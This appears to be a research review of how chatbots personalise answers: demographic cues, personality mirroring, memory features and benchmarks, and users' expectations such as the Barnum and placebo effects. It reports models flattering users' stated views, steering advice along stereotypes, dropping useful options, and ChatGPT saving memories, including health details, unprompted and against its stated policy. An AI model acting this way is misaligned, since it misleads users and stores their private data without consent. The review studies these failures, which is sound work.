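If models responded to identity itself, how they learned of it would matter little. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for health, salary or legal advice. They signalled the user's race and gender through a name, an explicit label or a real past conversation, and also used dialect to signal race. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

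Different cues for the same group often gave conflicting results. The researchers used the direction of the gap found under most cues as the reference. An audit using only one cue would have disagreed with that direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

The same study suggests that a model's answers can change whether or not it guesses the user's identity. When asked to infer race, OLMo 2 never identified writers of African American English as Black, yet its answers varied more by dialect than those of the other two models. But where a model's guess about race did predict its answers, the guess had a larger effect than the race the researchers had intended to signal.

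*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of cue across seven models and about 10.5 million responses. When users stated a trait in their own message, answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons. The number fell to nine when the cue was a real past conversation, and to one when it was a name in the developer's instructions. The researchers suggest that models may treat an explicit statement as a request for personalisation.

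### From opinions to politics

People can also reveal their politics through their opinions. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters in the US, on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party. They supplied these either through ChatGPT's memory or through custom instructions, a setting where users can describe themselves. They then asked eight questions that did not directly concern those issues, and put the same questions to an account with no such information.

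When asked for three things that could improve the world, ChatGPT with Republican opinions in its custom instructions suggested securing borders and supporting church programmes, although none of the opinions mentioned immigration or religion. With Democratic opinions, its suggestions included climate action and investment in education. When asked how climate change affects the world, ChatGPT gave similar answers in all cases.

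ChatGPT seems to have inferred opinions on some issues from opinions on others, because they often go together in American politics. It could do this without classifying the user as a Republican.

The evidence is weak, however, because the researchers mostly compared single answers. They measured the similarity of two answers as the number of distinct words in both divided by the number in either. The Republican answers based on memory and those based on custom instructions had an average similarity of 0.23. That is slightly lower than the 0.24 between Republican and Democratic answers obtained by the same method, so chance may explain much of the difference.

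### Adapting during a conversation

A chatbot's manner can also change as it responds to the user. In *Chameleon LLMs*, Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) simulated 1,000 conversations with each of seven models as the chatbot. GPT-4o mini played a user with a strong personality, such as "Chronically Cynical", in situations such as asking for a refund. The chatbot had a helper's role but no instructions about personality. Before and after each conversation, the researchers gave both models a 50-item questionnaire that scores each of the "Big Five" personality traits from 10 to 50.

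The chatbots tended to become more like the user. The more agreeable the simulated user was, the more the chatbot's agreeableness score rose, with an average correlation of 0.38 across models. The correlation was 0.34 for conscientiousness and 0.31 for extraversion, and it was weakest for emotional stability. These correlations are modest. At 0.38, the user's score accounts for about 14% of the variation in the chatbot's shift. Chatbots also became more agreeable when users were less emotionally stable, which looks more like soothing than imitation.

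In a separate set of longer conversations with one model, most of the change happened in the first few exchanges. When GPT-4o mini was the chatbot, instructing it not to imitate the user did not significantly reduce the effect.

Researchers can assign a simulated user's personality at random and run thousands of conversations by having two models talk to each other. These simulations can show how a chatbot responds to a certain kind of text, but not how often real people write that way. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users in their study were exaggerated. Simulations also cannot show how chatbots influence people. In that study, the simulated user's scores did not shift with the chatbot's initial personality, but GPT-4o mini was playing the user and had been told which character to play, so a person might respond quite differently.

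It is also unclear what the questionnaire measures. The second time, the chatbot answers with the whole conversation in its context, so it may just be continuing the tone of that text. The researchers did not test whether people would notice a change in its personality.

The researchers also checked their simulation results against 600 real conversations with ChatGPT, by giving GPT-4o mini the questionnaire as if it had been the chatbot. Its scores varied less than in the simulations, especially for emotional stability, but still tended to match the user's, with a correlation of 0.38 for extraversion. However, these users had never taken a personality test, so GPT-4o mini estimated their traits from the same transcripts that influenced its own scores. A lively conversation could have raised both extraversion scores, even if the chatbot had set the tone. To rule this out, researchers would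 need to test users' personalities before they start chatting.

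## What do memory features store, and how does it change later answers?

What a model infers about a user normally lasts only as long as the conversation. Memory features save some of that information as text, so it can affect answers months later and on other subjects.

Daniel's note about money could have started with a message like "Can you help me email the gas company? I can't pay this bill until Friday." The chatbot drafts the email. It also writes the sentence "User is worried about money" and passes it to a storage tool. Daniel didn't ask for a note or say he was worried. Months later, he asks in a new chat what GDP measures. With the note in its context, the model explains GDP correctly but finishes with advice on sticking to a budget.

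In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the notes in real ChatGPT accounts, which the model saved by sending them to a tool called "bio". Wang, Wu and colleagues used simulated users to test what models do with such information. When one of these users asked how GDP differs from GNP, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined both correctly and then compared GDP to crime statistics, because the user's profile described a retired police officer.

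### What ChatGPT saved about its users

Dash and colleagues collected data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, nearly all in Europe or the US, who had obtained it from OpenAI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The data from 65 of them included saved memories, 2,050 in total.

ChatGPT created most of these entries unprompted. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and found a request before only 4% of entries. The search terms they list are English, but 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. It would have to have missed a great many to change the finding that most entries were unprompted.

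GPT-4o labelled about 28% of the entries as containing personal data under the GDPR. The true share may be higher, since GPT-4o's labels matched human annotators' labels only 74% of the time and the law covers any information about an identifiable person, which could include nearly every entry in a user's account. Around 7% of entries contained data that the GDPR protects most strictly, usually health information. OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked, but 35% of participants had health information in their saved memories.

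GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of entries. Some are intimate, such as a note that the user fears failure when making major career decisions. But nearly three quarters of the psychological entries recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences, and only 14% recorded emotions.

The entries mostly matched what people had typed. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's history. This is a weak test of accuracy, because a false statement can reuse the user's words. The history also included earlier entries, so a mistaken entry could make a later one look supported. In a more direct check, GPT-4o rated how well the history supported each entry. It rated 77% as stating or paraphrasing what the user had said, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of the poorly supported entries probably came from uploaded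 files that GPT-4o did not see. Others were guesses. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", though the request could have been for a friend's party.

An accurate note can still mislead later because it leaves out the circumstances. For example, Daniel could not pay one bill until Friday, but the note leaves out when he could pay.

### Two ways to supply a memory

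A product that saves information needs a rule for when to give it to the model. The simplest rule is to include all of it in the context every time, which is how a user profile normally works. The model then receives Daniel's note whether he asks about mortgages, GDP or pancakes.

The alternative is retrieval, in which the software searches the saved material for each new question. It converts the question and every saved passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and compares them:

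similarity = (q · h) / (‖q‖ ‖h‖)

Here q and h are the embeddings of the question and a passage. The score is close to 1 when the two texts are about the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The software then gives the model the few passages with the highest scores.

Retrieval keeps many irrelevant notes away from the model, but it can still pick one just because its subject matches, as with Daniel's mortgage question. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for sleep audio and may get fast tracks because a saved preference mentions music with a strong rhythm. Some systems also return notes that aren't similar to the question at all. The systems tested in *OP-Bench* did this when a question had nothing to do with the user's past conversations, because they tended to return the best available matches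 rather than nothing.

The main chatbots seem to have favoured the simpler rule. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually put a fixed set of memories in the context at the start of each conversation. ChatGPT could save new memories after any message, while Claude saved them at the end of a session. This evidence comes largely from instructions that outsiders extracted from the products in 2025, so it doesn't establish how all three work in late 2026.

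ChatGPT has changed since then. IT之家's *OpenAI升级ChatGPT记忆系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces the memory feature back to April 2024, when it consisted of saved notes. A year later OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that goes through past chats and organises what it finds about the user. In June 2026 the company based the whole memory system on an improved version of dreaming. Gangwar's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026) reports that the new system can update memories as time passes, and that OpenAI released it first to paying users in the US, with free users to follow within weeks.

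Updating could help with notes like Daniel's if the system learns that he has paid the bill. The redesign also seems to move ChatGPT from separate notes towards a continually revised profile, and profiles have caused more problems than retrieved memories in tests.

### Testing profiles and retrieval separately

Wang, Wu and colleagues built a framework called PRISK to compare the two, and used it to test 13 models. Each simulated user had a profile with ten entries: age, gender, marital status, profession, education, economic status, physical health, mental health, emotional state and a stated preference. Each user also had a set of past conversations, written by a language model, that were close in subject to the test question but contained nothing useful for answering it. For example, if the question was about the causes of the French Revolution, a past conversation might mention that the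 user had visited Paris and enjoyed the food.

The models answered under four conditions: with no user data, with the profile, with retrieved conversations, and with both. In the retrieval condition, a step called a router first checked whether the question needed any memories. If it did, the software supplied the three closest passages.

The 3,000 test cases cover three faults. The first is irrelevant personalisation, such as the police comparison in the answer about GDP. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means no irrelevant details.

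Sycophantic bias includes agreement sycophancy, such as reassuring a user who is clearly in the wrong, and perspective sycophancy, or giving up a neutral position to match the user's preferences. For perspective sycophancy, the judge compared each answer with a general one and scored how far it had shifted towards the user's view. The best score is again 100.

Preference narrowing means leaving out options that would have been useful to the user, because the answer was fitted to their profile. The researchers measured it with useful-item recall:

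recall = useful options named in the answer / all options useful to this user

Suppose Daniel asks how he could earn some extra money, and 12 options would be useful to him. A general answer includes nine of them, so its recall is 9/12, or 0.75. An answer based on his profile includes four, so its recall is 4/12, or 0.33. All four may be good suggestions, but the answer leaves out the other eight.

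These are the average scores across the 13 models, with recall as a percentage:

| Measure (higher is better) | No user data | Profile | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personalisation | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Useful-item recall | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| Avoiding sycophantic bias | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

The profile lowered every score more than retrieval did, and adding retrieval to the profile made little further difference.

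Scores varied widely between models. With a profile, GPT-5.4-mini scored 97.3 for avoiding irrelevant personalisation, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.7. On sycophantic bias, scores fell when a profile was added, from 55.1 to 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 99.8 to 59.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

However, the scores for individual models are too inconsistent to support a reliable ranking. The main results and a separate check on how many passages to retrieve both included a condition with a profile plus three passages. In that condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6 for avoiding irrelevant personalisation in the main results and 51.0 in the check, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.1 in the main results and 20.0 in the check.

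### What does a score near 100 mean?

Models given both a profile and memories scored 54 out of 100 for avoiding irrelevant personalisation, on questions chosen so that the personal information would be useless. Models without user data scored close to 100, but this is not evidence of good judgement, because a model cannot mention a police career it has never been told about. The average fall of 45.9 points between the two conditions therefore adds no information beyond the score of 54.

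The baseline for sycophantic bias is hard to interpret for a different reason. If the judge measures how far an answer has moved from a general answer, an answer written without user data should score close to 100, because it is itself a general answer. Most models did, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 49.0, even though it had no user preference to follow. Some general answers may happen to match the user's preference, in which case the low score would reflect coincidence rather than sycophancy.

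The baseline is more informative for useful-item recall, because a general answer can easily miss options that would suit the user. It is also more informative for accuracy on standard test questions in maths, common sense and general knowledge, where the right answer is the same for everybody. Adding a profile lowered this accuracy by up to 4.3% in the three models with reported results, which is a small but clear loss.

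### Why the profile does most of the damage

In a statistical analysis of the judge's scores, the profile lowered the average score by about two points on the five-point scale, both for irrelevant personalisation and for sycophantic bias. Retrieved conversations lowered the average by 0.01 points for irrelevant personalisation and 0.56 points for sycophantic bias.

Part of the explanation is probably that the model always saw the profile. The router could leave out memories when it classified a factual question as not needing them, so that the model saw nothing personal, but it couldn't leave out the profile. Results from *OP-Bench* support this, because the memory systems there retrieved something even for unrelated questions, and with simple retrieval, GPT-4o-mini's score on those questions fell from 99.9 to 77.6. PRISK's comparison of profiles with conversations is therefore just as much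 a comparison of information the model always sees with information the router can leave out.

The form of the profile may matter too. It is a short list of personal facts, including the user's mental health and emotional state, in a personalisation prompt attached to the question. A model could easily treat that as a request to use the facts. Weeber and colleagues suggested that a model might do the same when users state a trait outright.

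A user's stated preference has a particularly strong effect on sycophantic bias. One simulated user favoured scientific realism, dismissed the rival theory of epistemological anarchism, and asked how influential the philosopher Paul Feyerabend had been. Feyerabend was the rival theory's best-known advocate, and the judge found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer played down his importance. To test whether such preferences cause the slant, Wang, Wu and colleagues reversed them. The slant of the answer also reversed in 94.8% of cases.

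This is good evidence of cause and effect, since a model with a settled assessment of Feyerabend would have given both users the same one. It is weaker evidence of how often answers are slanted, because the test followed an analysis of questions that had already produced sycophantic answers. In that analysis, the researchers put 1,000 such questions to the models with 20 different profiles. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the profiles produced a sycophantic answer. Only 5.5% of the questions depended on a few particular profiles. Models seem to side with most kinds of user, and the user's stated preference determines which side they take.

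### Options that disappear

To measure narrowing, the researchers combined 50 simulated users with 100 requests for advice. They pooled all the answers to each request into a list of distinct options, usually about 20, and had a language model mark which ones would be useful to each user. They then checked how many of those useful options appeared in the answers each user received.

The missing options followed familiar stereotypes. When users asked how to earn extra income, the assistant mostly suggested online surveys and other small digital tasks to those aged 22 or under. It suggested selling crafts more often to women, and better-paid work such as consulting less often to people in poor health. The researchers compared 42 options across several traits, so a few of these differences could be due to chance.

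It is unclear how severe the narrowing is. In the main results, average recall nearly halved when models had a profile, but the statistical analysis, which used 800 answers for each fault, estimated the profile's effect on recall at only 5.5 percentage points. Only a little of the lost recall returned when models were told to consider first whether they needed the personal information.

Lower recall doesn't always mean a worse answer, since four well-chosen options may be more useful to Daniel than nine. Human annotators rated the narrower answers 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness on average, and the general ones 4.6. On the questions that tested irrelevant personalisation, they preferred the answers written with a profile, by 3.4 to 3.1. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that whether these changes are desirable depends on the product's purpose. That is reasonable for a stray remark about someone's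 job, which the user can see and ignore. It is less reasonable for omissions, because Daniel would have to see the longer list to know what his answer left out.

### Three other benchmarks

Three other groups of researchers have tested for the misuse of memories in different ways:

| Source | Test | Information about the user | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OP-Bench* | 1,700 questions, six models | Long past conversations of 20 simulated users, supplied by four memory systems | Scores 26.2% to 61.1% lower than without memory |
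| Pulipaka and colleagues | 500 questions, 18 models | Four to 16 short notes, all in the context | Median failure rate of 53% for misuse of irrelevant notes and 97.8% for sycophancy |
| Feng and colleagues | 953 pairs of a question and a preference, four models | One preference, or several in a harder version | Models correctly ignored an irrelevant preference 6% to 38% of the time, and people 86% |

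*OP-Bench* tests for irrelevant personalisation, sycophancy and repetition. Repetition here means giving similar answers to different questions because the same memories keep reappearing. Simple retrieval lowered scores less than systems that summarise or organise the user's history. For GPT-4o-mini, the overall score fell by 32.7% with simple retrieval and by 51.3% with a system called MemU.

Over-personalisation is evidently not just a side effect of good recall. Among the more elaborate systems, MEMOS answered 77.9% of questions correctly on a separate test of recall, compared with 48.7% for simple retrieval. But Mem0, another elaborate system, answered only 6.1% correctly and still lowered the overall score by 44.3%.

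The researchers also looked at attention, the weighting that determines how much a model draws on each part of its context. The models gave memories more than twice as much attention per word as the question. This fits the idea that memories crowd out the user's question, although attention alone does not prove what caused an answer.

The failure rates that Pulipaka and colleagues report are the most alarming of the three, but their method pushed the rates up. They used a search procedure that varied the notes and questions and kept the combinations most likely to make models fail. They also asked each question three times and counted it as a failure if any one of the answers was bad. If p is the chance that a single answer is bad, the chance of at least one bad answer in three is

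F = 1 − (1 − p)³

With p = 0.22, F is about 0.53, so a model that fails on 53% of the questions may give bad answers as little as 22% of the time. The same calculation for sycophancy gives at least 72%, so those results are still poor after the adjustment.

One of the researchers' checks helps explain why models misuse irrelevant notes. When they randomly swapped the notes between questions, failures fell by a factor of two to 12. The models were quite good at ignoring notes unrelated to the question, and struggled with notes that had a tempting but misleading connection to it.

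Feng and colleagues used their benchmark, RPEval, to test whether models can judge if a preference should have no effect, some effect or a decisive effect on an answer. GPT-5 ignored an irrelevant preference only 12% of the time, although the prompt included a reminder to consider whether the preference applied. When the context contained three to eight irrelevant preferences, GPT-5 never ignored them all, while people did so 75% of the time.

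The models showed the same tendency in written replies as in classification, often overusing preferences and rarely neglecting them. The replies needed a separate check because a model could misjudge a preference and still write a sensible answer. Failures from a commercial assistant showed similar patterns, though a collection of known failures can't show how common they are.

All these studies found that models use personal information when they shouldn't, and two of them suggest that recall and restraint are separate skills. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro failed to make full use of a helpful memory only 4% of the time, but it failed every sycophancy question. GPT-4o misused irrelevant notes on 13% of questions, but it failed 53% of the questions where memory would have helped, so its low rate of misuse seems to come partly from making little use of memory at all.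 Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well at both, with failure rates of 18% for irrelevant notes and 2% for helpful ones, so a model can have both skills.

Findings differ on whether larger or more capable models do better. Feng and colleagues report that stronger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the smallest of their four models did worst, at 6%. In PRISK, the larger Qwen3 models resisted irrelevant personalisation better than the smaller ones. Pulipaka and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. These results give little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models grow.

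### What simulated users leave out

The benchmarks mostly use questions for which personal information is useless or misleading, so they don't measure how often models misuse it in ordinary chats. If nine out of ten of Daniel's questions need his history or are unrelated to it, he will rarely encounter these failures.

Every simulated user in PRISK has a complete and accurate profile that includes their mental health, whereas only about a third of the people studied by Dash and colleagues had any health information in their saved memories. Real notes can be wrong or out of date, and some concern other people. Benchmarks with simulated users could therefore overstate the harm from sensitive details and miss the harm from mistakes. Real users can also delete a note or tell the chatbot to forget something. Wang, Wu and colleagues note that an earlier study of how real conversation histories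 affect answers looked only at excessive agreement.

Longer conversations may make less difference. When Pulipaka and colleagues put 150 of their questions at the end of simulated conversations, the failure rates stayed close to those for questions asked on their own.

Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, watched 20 people at a US university build personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts, which could draw on stored memories. Thirteen participants noticed personalisation, and for eight of them ChatGPT filled in whole sections with things it already knew. One had previously used ChatGPT to edit her CV and found she didn't need to change the skills it listed on her site. Participants generally liked personalisation when it saved them effort, and disliked it when it brought in unrelated conversations.

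All 13 described personalised text, and none mentioned the design or the code. The researchers suspect that users don't notice personalisation in these areas. Their main evidence is a separate experiment in which GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 generated 800 websites from requests that differed only in the user's name and age. In a sample of 120 personal sites, 25 of the 30 for older men listed woodworking as a skill, and none of the others did. The code also differed. GPT-4.1 wrote an average of 77 lines of styling code for older users' personal sites and 100 for younger users', while DeepSeek's online shops had more files for men than for women.

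That experiment tested how models use a name and an age in new chats with no saved memories, so it doesn't show what memory adds. The 20 real accounts don't show how much stored information contributed either, because no participant repeated the task with memory switched off. Three participants expressed no colour preference and got blue and white sites, but that was also the usual scheme in the experiment, so it looks more like a default than personalisation.

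## How do users' expectations make an answer personal?

An answer can seem personal even if the chatbot has used no information about the user. Ruth's second mortgage answer seemed personal to her because of a general sentence that began "If a jump in payments would keep you awake at night".

A user's expectations can make an answer seem personal in two ways. They can affect how she reads it. If she expects the chatbot to understand her, she may mistake a general sentence for one tailored to her. They can also affect what she writes. If she thinks of the chatbot as a sympathetic adviser, she may mention that she has been lying awake over her bills, and the model will probably adapt its answer to that. She is then right to think the answer is tailored, but only because her expectation changed the question.

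### General statements that seem to fit

The first effect, known as the Barnum effect, is the tendency to accept vague statements as accurate descriptions of oneself. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), an MIT master's thesis, traces the research to a 1949 study by Forer. His participants rated generic personality statements as highly accurate when they believed he had tailored the statements to them. Later studies found that people accept favourable descriptions more readily than unfavourable ones.

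The sentence Ruth read is well suited to this effect. Many borrowers would lose sleep over a jump in payments, and the sentence can't be wrong about anyone because it begins with "if". Ruth herself decides that it applies to her, then credits the chatbot with knowing that.

Lee tested the effect by giving 238 people invented predictions. The participants first filled in questionnaires about astrology and personality, then played an investment game in which they divided $10,000 of virtual money between high-, medium- and low-risk investments over ten rounds. Each person then read three predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Lee had fixed all the predictions in advance. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that they would invest rationally and earn higher returns, and the other half read that they would be impulsive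 and earn less.

Participants rated the predictions from 1 to 7. Lee estimated that the positive AI predictions scored 5.50 for how personalised they seemed, compared with 3.88 for the negative ones. The positive predictions therefore scored 42% higher for personalisation, and they scored 36% higher for validity. Such percentages depend on where the scale starts, so the gap in points is more informative. For personalisation it was about 1.6 out of a possible six, which is large for predictions that had nothing to do with how anyone had played.

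It is less clear why people felt this way. The positive predictions may have been more accurate for many participants, since someone who had invested carefully in the game had good reason to reject a prediction that they would be impulsive. No participant read the same prediction labelled as general, so the experiment shows that flattering predictions seem more personal than unflattering ones, but not how much the belief in tailoring adds to that impression.

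Positive predictions also had a similar advantage when they supposedly came from astrology or personality psychology, so the effect was not specific to AI. People who believed those predictions tended to believe the AI ones too, and neither an analytical thinking style nor familiarity with the source made a significant difference. There is therefore little reason to expect that users who know more about AI will be immune.

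Lee also cites a contrary result from an experiment on film recommendations. Personalised lists scored slightly lower for quality than general ones, though the difference could have been due to chance. People can check a list of films against their own taste, so the Barnum effect may be weaker for these lists than for predictions about the future.

Three earlier experiments on personalised messages compared whether the sender had tailored a message with whether the recipient believed it was tailored. Some recipients mistook tailored messages for general ones, and others did the reverse. Messages were more effective when recipients believed they were tailored, whether or not the sender had tailored them.

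That finding concerns single messages, and a chatbot's user has many more chances to notice whether it has any information about them. Users' perceptions are partly accurate. In a five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people rated chatbots that had information about them as clearly more personalised than one that had none. Liking a piece of advice might also make a person readier to say that it was meant for them.

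### What belief can do without any AI

Some experiments have removed the AI altogether. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, borrowed the idea from medicine, where patients can feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient. In their study, 369 people solved word puzzles online. Nobody received any help, but the researchers told a third of them that an AI system would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them. They told another third that it would adjust the difficulty according to their mistakes. The rest expected no help.

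Both descriptions raised people's expectations of how well they would do, but did not significantly change their error rate. In a second experiment, 100 people worked both with and without the supposed webcam system. They rated their performance higher when they thought the system was helping, but again their error rate did not change significantly. People with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but this doesn't show that optimism helped them, because people who are good at puzzles have reason to expect to do well.

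These expectations proved hard to lower. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked 66 people to identify which of two letters had appeared for a twentieth of a second. The researchers told one group that the AI system was unreliable and had reduced earlier users' performance and raised their stress. They told the other group the reverse. Both groups expected to do better with the system than without it, and a second study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations.

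People also showed some signs of behaving differently. Kloft and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one answer or the other builds up at some rate until it reaches a threshold and the person responds. When people thought the AI was switched on, the estimated rate was higher and they tended to perform better, so the belief may have made them pay closer attention.

These studies measured what people expected of themselves in puzzles and letter tasks, not how they responded to a chatbot's advice. They show that people can think better of their own performance when they believe an AI is helping them, even if it isn't. Concluding that Ruth will value a general mortgage answer more highly because she thinks it is about her goes beyond these findings. She also won't have an error rate to check soon after a mortgage decision to see whether her confidence was justified.

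### When the belief changes the conversation

In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues at MIT and Arizona State University tested whether expectations also affect what people write to a chatbot and what it writes back. Pataranutaporn told ASU News that the placebo effect inspired the study (*Friend or foe?*, 2023).

Zewe, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, describes an experiment in which researchers recruited 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. They told one group that the chatbot cared about users' well-being, another that it had no motives, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple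 rules.

Of those who read the positive description, 88% believed the chatbot was empathetic, and 79% of the neutral group believed it was neutral. Only 44% of the negative group believed the description they had read. Like the participants in Kloft and colleagues' experiment, many people did not accept a negative description of an AI system. The positive group also rated their chatbots higher for mental health advice, although every group had used the same chatbots.

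The researchers describe a feedback loop in which a description changes what the user believes about the chatbot, that belief changes how the user writes, and the chatbot replies in a similar tone. People who thought the chatbot was caring wrote more positively, and its replies became more positive too. The reverse happened with people who thought it was malicious. Both trends grew stronger as the conversations went on.

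The first step has the best support because the researchers randomly assigned the description each person read. The later steps are less certain. The researchers could not assign beliefs, and people who readily accept that a chatbot cares may write more cheerfully anyway. Each side's tone also affects the other's during a conversation, so it is hard to tell which side led.

The descriptions mattered more for GPT-3 than for ELIZA, which is weak evidence that expectations affected the replies themselves and not only how people read them. If expectations affected only the reading, the descriptions might have mattered about equally for both chatbots. GPT-3's replies can reflect a user's tone more readily than ELIZA's, which follow simple rules. But GPT-3's replies were also more convincing, which may have made a description easier to believe.

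Zewe's account covers the tone of the conversations but not the advice given, and a friendlier exchange need not lead to different advice. The advice is more likely to change when trust leads the user to disclose something, as when Ruth mentions her sleepless nights.

### From the user's words to the model's position

A later experiment, *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), tested how far a chatbot's position moves in response to what the user writes. In the study, 266 US adults considered questions such as whether schools should encourage parents to use GPS trackers for their children. Some debated the question for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to take the opposite side. In one version, GPT-4o also received the person's demographic details, a one-sentence self-description and their opinions. A control group only read a statement of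 the opposing view.

The researchers measured how far each side had moved by the end, in points on a five-point scale of agreement:

| Condition | Average change in the person | Average change in GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People changed their minds only slightly more after a debate than after reading a statement, while GPT-4o's position shifted considerably more. The gap between the user's position and GPT-4o's narrowed in 133 of the 166 debates, and in 89 of those GPT-4o moved more than the user. Its position was most likely to shift after the user told a personal story. Ruth's situation is similar, because a user who expects a sympathetic listener has more reason to tell a personal story.

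The participants noticed little of this. There was no statistically significant difference in how sycophantic they rated the personalised and standard chatbots. Users can therefore miss real tailoring as well as imagine it where there is none.

The experiment may exaggerate how easily a chatbot changes its position. The researchers assigned GPT-4o the position it defended, and it may abandon an assigned position more readily than one it would give by default. Jiang and colleagues also didn't vary what people believed about the chatbot, so their results concern the effect of users' words, regardless of what led users to write them.

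### What people think the chatbot remembers

Users' beliefs about memory affect both how they read an answer and what they put in a question. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about how they thought chatbot memory worked, using ChatGPT as the main example. Their answers fell into four groups:

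- Memory lasts only as long as the conversation. One participant said it existed only within "the same dialogue window".
- The company adds conversations to the model's training data, so that what one person types becomes part of the model everyone uses.
- The system processes what the user writes, for example by summarising it or picking out points to store separately.
- They didn't know. One person was unsure whether a memory function existed, and an AI researcher in the group had never used it.

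The third idea is closest to how ChatGPT's saved memories work. The first is correct for a chatbot that has no memory feature or has it switched off, so people may have learned it from earlier products and never had reason to revise it. People who hold the second are confusing memory with training, though a company may also train models on users' chats.

Beliefs like these affect what people do. Some participants who thought memory ended with the chat window started a new chat to clear the context when the model got stuck on a bad instruction. That removes the old conversation from the context but doesn't remove saved memories. Participants who thought their chats became training data worried about other users seeing them. Across the group, some people withheld or disguised personal details to protect themselves.

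Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common each belief is. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) cites earlier research in which most users assumed that sensitive disclosures stayed within one chat. Most of the ChatGPT users Wang, Beeghly and colleagues surveyed in 2025 did not know about its memory bank. Awareness was higher in the website study by Entezami and Endres, where 15 of 20 participants knew that ChatGPT could share information between chats, though only 12 were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat.

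Suppose Daniel believes each chat starts afresh. After the chatbot recommends a fixed rate, he opens a new chat to get a second opinion, and it recommends a fixed rate again. He takes this as independent confirmation, although the same saved note about money may have influenced both answers. Someone who believes the chatbot remembers everything can make the opposite mistake. She may leave out her plans to move house because she mentioned them last year, then assume a general answer accounts for them.

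### Roles that a chatbot doesn't have

People also have expectations about what sort of partner they are talking to. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2025), in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, use the term "social misattribution" for cases where people give a chatbot a social identity, such as a role, that its technical capabilities don't justify. They see this as a more advanced form of treating a machine as human, and argue that it arises from the social setting of a conversation. Their paper is a conceptual analysis rather than an experiment.

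The role a user gives a chatbot affects what they expect of it. If Ruth treats the chatbot as her financial adviser, she may assume that it has reviewed her finances, remembers what she told it and would warn her about a bad decision. A human adviser might have a professional duty to do these things. The chatbot can write like an adviser without doing any of them, which can make a general statement sound like a conclusion about her case.

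People can respond socially to a machine without thinking it is a person. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, review experiments from the 1990s in which people returned a computer's politeness and favoured computers on their own team, even though they denied that computers deserved such treatment. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), a user of the companion app Replika found it easier to confide in because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". This user treated Replika as a confidant partly because they knew it was a bot. But people also expect a confidant to keep secrets, and whether Replika does so depends on the company that runs it. Some participants kept their deepest secrets to themselves.

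The way others describe a chatbot can encourage or discourage such roles. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports experiments in which short messages described language models as machines, tools or companions. The messages changed participants' beliefs about the models' mental capacities, such as whether a model can have intentions or know things. Participants who saw the machine version also relied less on logically inconsistent answers.

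However, changing people's view of a chatbot does not always change its influence on them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that research has not settled whether a model has more influence on people who view it favourably. In one earlier study it cites, people rated a persuasive model no differently from a neutral one. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) states its main finding in its title. The researchers measured influence by asking people whether they had been in the right in a personal situation and whether they intended to make amends. Correcting Ruth's idea of the chatbot might therefore make her trust it less without making her less likely to follow its advice.

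### What is tested and what is inferred

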